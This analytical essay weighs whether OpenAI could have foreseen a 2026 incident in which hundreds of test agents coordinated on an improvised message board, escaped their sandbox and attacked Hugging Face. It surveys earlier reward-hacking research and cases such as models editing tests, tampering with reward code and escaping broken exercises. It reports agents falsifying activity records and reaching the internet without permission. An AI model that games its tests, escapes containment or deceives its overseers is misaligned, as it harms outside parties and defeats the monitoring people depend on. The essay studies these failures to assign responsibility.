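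In January 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied whether more capable agents are more likely to exploit flawed rewards. They built such rewards into four simulated tasks, including controlling traffic and managing an epidemic, and varied the agents' size and training time, among other things. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and did worse at the real goal. In one traffic simulation, the reward was average speed, and a larger model learned to keep cars from joining the motorway so that those already on it could drive fast. Some of these changes came suddenly once agents passed a certain level of ability. A developer who knew this work had reason to repeat tests for reward hacking on each stronger model, even if a weaker one had passed.

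In June 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic rewarded a language model for increasingly serious kinds of cheating, from flattering users about politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model edited that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those cases it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model without this training never edited the code in 100,000 attempts. The tampering was rare even after training designed to encourage it, but the experiment showed that rewarding smaller cheats could lead to tampering that nobody had rewarded.

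The closest precedent for the Hugging Face attack came three months later, in OpenAI's system card for its o1 model. OpenAI had set o1 a hacking exercise, but the computer it was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a mistake in the set-up of the surrounding test system and used it to start a new copy of the target that output the answer. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, but noted that when the goal proved impossible, the model had gathered more resources and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way. So from September 2024 there was a public example of a model going outside a hacking exercise when the exercise broke, though it stayed within OpenAI's systems.

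### The coding models of early 2025

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, along with a tool that let it edit and run users' code. The kind of harm here is software that appears to work but doesn't, the mechanism is training that rewards passing tests regardless of how the model passes them, and the exact incident is one user's broken project.

In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported that, when coding, the model sometimes returned the values a test expected instead of solving the general problem, and sometimes changed the test itself, usually after several failed attempts. Anthropic attributed this to reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The company said its monitoring had detected the behaviour during training and that it had partly reduced the problem before launch. Although the card came out with the model, both the kind of harm and the mechanism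 were therefore known before release, and Anthropic had already observed the failure in this model.

Foreseeability is therefore easy to establish in this case, and any dispute is about blame. Programmers can review a model's changes before using them, and Anthropic had warned them to expect this problem. But the card did not state how often the model cheated, so customers could not judge how much checking they needed. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its next models were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts on tasks that invited them. This shows that the problem could be measured and reduced, but not that Anthropic already knew how to reduce it in February.

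Before OpenAI released its o3 model on 16 April 2025, it had observed reward hacking in one of its own models and published a way to detect it. In March, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model in training that made programs quit early so that the tests would count as passed. The model often wrote down its plan first. A second model that read this reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions.

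METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tested o3 before its release and reported that the model had tried to cheat in 1% to 2% of all attempts. In a more detailed report in June 2025, METR said o3 had cheated in 0.7% of 1,087 runs on one set of tasks and in about 30% of 128 runs on another, where it could read the scoring code. In one case, it rewrote the timer meant to measure its program's speed. The June figures came too late to show what either company knew at release. But METR had used ordinary tasks and read the transcripts, so OpenAI could have made similar measurements before launch.

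### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the relevant decision is to start the test, not to release a product. The cut-off date is 7 July, when OpenAI's cybersecurity tests resumed after a security incident on its own research systems, according to its technical report (August 2026). The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden data. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. It intended the agents to work separately, without internet access.

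In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators also read the reasons the agents had written down. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the automatic scorer so that they could fool it, although people at first assumed they wanted to steal the test answers. They had worked out within hours how to produce the correct hidden data for any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

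This was reward hacking, and it centred on tasks that models could not solve honestly, as the way they are trained would suggest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The investigation is good evidence about the scale of the attack and the agents' stated reasons, but much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI should have foreseen it. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which left out the earlier incidents in training, and the questions it agreed with the investigators did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI models to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though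 the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that a report produced on these terms should not be called independent.

### The warning signs inside OpenAI

OpenAI published a detailed chronology in August, so outsiders know an unusual amount about what happened inside the company before the cut-off date. But OpenAI reconstructed part of the chronology afterwards, and people at the company learned of some events only after the dates it gives.

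| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Agents in training began leaving notes for one another | OpenAI does not say |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this, and some use of the message board |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test took control of a shared internal service | OpenAI does not say |
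| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The service failed and a second alert followed | Security staff found the intrusion, closed the known routes and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | The tests resumed | Leaders of the security response did not yet understand the significance of the messages |

In its technical report, OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their own work. That might have been a good defence in April, but by 7 July most of these factors had already appeared together in the same test. Agents had shared their findings on the message board and taken over an internal service, and staff had traced the activity to ExploitGym ten days earlier.

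The repairs are a better argument in OpenAI's defence. Its staff had closed the routes they knew about, and the agents escaped the second time through a flaw that nobody had known about. But OpenAI had just watched agents find one unknown flaw in the service, so it had reason to expect them to find another.

OpenAI had also built monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It now estimates that its monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is for its August system, which OpenAI says it had improved with the benefit of hindsight, so the July version might have been slower or missed the activity. Still, OpenAI had shown in March 2025 that this kind of monitoring could catch reward hacking. Running the existing monitors, or delaying the tests until someone had reviewed the late-May observations,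 would have been a small burden compared with the damage that hundreds of hacking agents could do.

OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ in how much the company concedes. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The shorter post uses "should" instead of "could", which comes close to accepting blame.

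How clear the signs were at the time depends on how many other alerts OpenAI's staff received in those weeks. Letting the test continue looks careless if the June alert was one of three, but is easier to understand if it was one of 3,000. Even then, an alert that led to agents breaking into internal systems would have stood out.

### The case against OpenAI

In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general told OpenAI that it had been "on notice of the risks". They relied on press reports that an agent had left notes on how to get around OpenAI's controls, and that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests. They also repeated the theory that the agents were trying to get an answer key, which the investigators corrected three weeks later. The letter is therefore a poor source for the agents' motive, and its account of the earlier signs is only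 as reliable as those press reports.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. The state claims unfair competition and public nuisance rather than negligence, so the court may not have to apply the negligence test of foreseeability. Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated the allegation on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In a separate suit, a public-interest law nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

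The public evidence that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous mostly concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. On 26 June, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way. The cheating made it impossible to say how capable Sol was. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, Sol could complete tasks that take a person 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, but more than 270 hours if it counted as success. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, so the company can't claim it was unaware of the findings.

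OpenAI can object that Sol played only a small part. Greenblatt (2026) puts its share of the activity at roughly 5%, with the rest coming from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. METR's warning gave OpenAI a reason to check its other models for the same tendency, but it was not evidence about the research model. That evidence would have to come from the research model's training. OpenAI found only in a review after the attack that serious cheating had increased during one of the training runs that produced the model.

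System cards are less useful for establishing what was foreseeable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol's hacking ability as "High", but it is dated 9 July, two days after the cut-off date. R&D World quotes an admission in a GPT-5.6 card that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. The article seems to have been online by 2 July, so an earlier version of the card probably existed, and an investigator would need an archived copy to confirm its contents.

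California also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's introduction does not date these cases. If most of them came before 7 July, they would be powerful evidence that OpenAI had plenty of warning. But if none had hurt anyone, they could also support OpenAI's side, because staff might reasonably have thought the next one would be harmless too.

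Internal messages could settle much of this, but California and OpenAI are disputing access to them. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that the only messages it handed over were redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI told reporters that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. The most useful records would be internal messages, not external ones, that show what the on-call staff wrote on 27 June, what the team that saw the message board in May told its managers, and who approved the restart.

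Those records may well survive, because the 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI in August to preserve material on earlier incidents and on any staff concerns about safeguards. Alabama had also sent a subpoena by late August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### "Identified by every major AI lab"

Smalley reports that OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Taken at face value, this helps the state, because if every major lab had recognised that its agents might misbehave in this way, a reasonable developer should have expected it. OpenAI would be conceding that the mechanism was known in order to argue that it was no worse than its competitors.

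But OpenAI made the statement in November and did not say when the other laboratories had identified the problem. Some of the best-known examples came after the attack. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked outside systems during testing, and on 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute detected data leaving one of its testing systems. None of this shows what OpenAI could have known on 7 July.

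Some earlier evidence supports OpenAI's claim. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to do so. All four companies therefore had reason to know about the general problem before the attack, so the claim supports foreseeability more than it weakens it.

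Industry practice is a better argument about blame. If every laboratory ran similar tests with similar precautions, OpenAI can say that it met the standard of its industry. This would not be a complete defence, because US courts sometimes find a whole industry's practice inadequate. The comparison would also have to be with laboratories that had seen the same warning signs. OpenAI restarted a test two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, and other companies might not have done the same.

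### From cheating on a test to harming an outsider

The boat that drove in circles harmed nobody, and a model that edits a test mainly harms the person who asked for the code. Critics who call the Hugging Face attack foreseeable from those examples alone define the failure too broadly. They need a precedent in which a model left the environment it was supposed to work in.

Two public reports came closer: OpenAI's account of o1 in 2024 and a test of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the Mythos test, in which a researcher challenged an early version to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went further than asked and found a way to reach the wider internet. This is strong evidence of ability but weaker evidence of what a model would do without an instruction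 to escape. Together, the two cases gave a developer reason to expect that a capable model stuck on a hacking test might leave the sandbox, after which any system it could reach on the internet was a possible target.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. METR adds new cases as it finds them, so an investigator would need a copy of the list from early July to know how many were public by then.

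Several closer precedents existed but had not been published. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the security company Xbow said after the attack that one of its agents had broken into a system seven months earlier, stolen credentials and used them to explore the target's Slack workspace. Staff had forgotten to switch on the agent's safeguards. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), the head of Horizon3.ai describes an agent that got past a badly configured firewall in 2019 and began scanning systems outside its owner's home network. The UK institute (AISI) reported on 21 July that a model given a task that was accidentally impossible had run code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes.

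These accounts show that the problem was knowable, because people who ran powerful agents were discovering it independently. They don't show that the knowledge was accessible, because a developer who read everything public on 7 July would not have found these accounts. KQED also reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape, in which a model posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, the day before the company admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. Investigators should confirm that date, since a disclosure before 7 July would strengthen the case against OpenAI. California's disclosure law is probably one reason so little was public. It requires companies to report only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and according to KQED it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

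Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, says the company had considered the danger long before the attack. Herbert-Voss told KQED that a focus of the job had been what happens when models can "reward-hack their way through the infrastructure they use". This describes the mechanism almost exactly. But Herbert-Voss said it after the attack and now runs a security company, so dated notes from Herbert-Voss's time at OpenAI would be much better evidence.

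### Hundreds of agents acting together

The scale of the Hugging Face attack and the cooperation among the agents were new. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things that Cotra, one of the investigators, had wrong before the work began. Cotra had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, perhaps to steal answers. The investigators instead found large teams that divided up work, agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and attempts to falsify the records of what the agents had done. Six months earlier, according to Cotra, a typical public example of reward hacking was a single agent that edited a test or opened a file of answers.

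This is better evidence of surprise than most statements made after an accident. Cotra already knew that the attack had happened, which should have made its features easier to guess, but still expected something much smaller. However, Cotra is only one specialist and wrote the list after learning what had really happened. A LessWrong reader similarly wrote in retrospect that people had long predicted ruthless, deceptive pursuit of arbitrary goals, but not details such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice their own scores.

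OpenAI had more reason than outsiders to expect the cooperation. It trains some models to delegate work to other agents, and now thinks this training taught them to look for partners even when OpenAI had not given them a way to communicate. Some of its staff had seen the message board in May and again in June. They could have foreseen that agents would help one another, though probably not that hundreds would join one attack.

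By 7 July 2026, public sources already covered the kind of harm, reward hacking, and the possibility that a model would step outside a broken test. People had long warned that AI agents might break into computers. The full mechanism, in which a model attacks an uninvolved company to score better, was not yet publicly known but could have been worked out. OpenAI could nearly have identified the mechanism from its own records, so it should have treated another escape as likely. Nobody could have predicted the particular flaws or the sequence of messages. The choice of victim was less surprising, because agents had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, though OpenAI has not said whether anyone noticed at the time.

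Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents achieved things that a single agent probably could not have, so anyone who expected agents to work alone would have underestimated the chance of a serious break-in. But OpenAI did not need to foresee 700 attacking agents to take the right precautions. A sandbox with no route to the internet, or a monitor that stops the test at the first sign of escape, helps against one agent for the same reasons it helps against hundreds.
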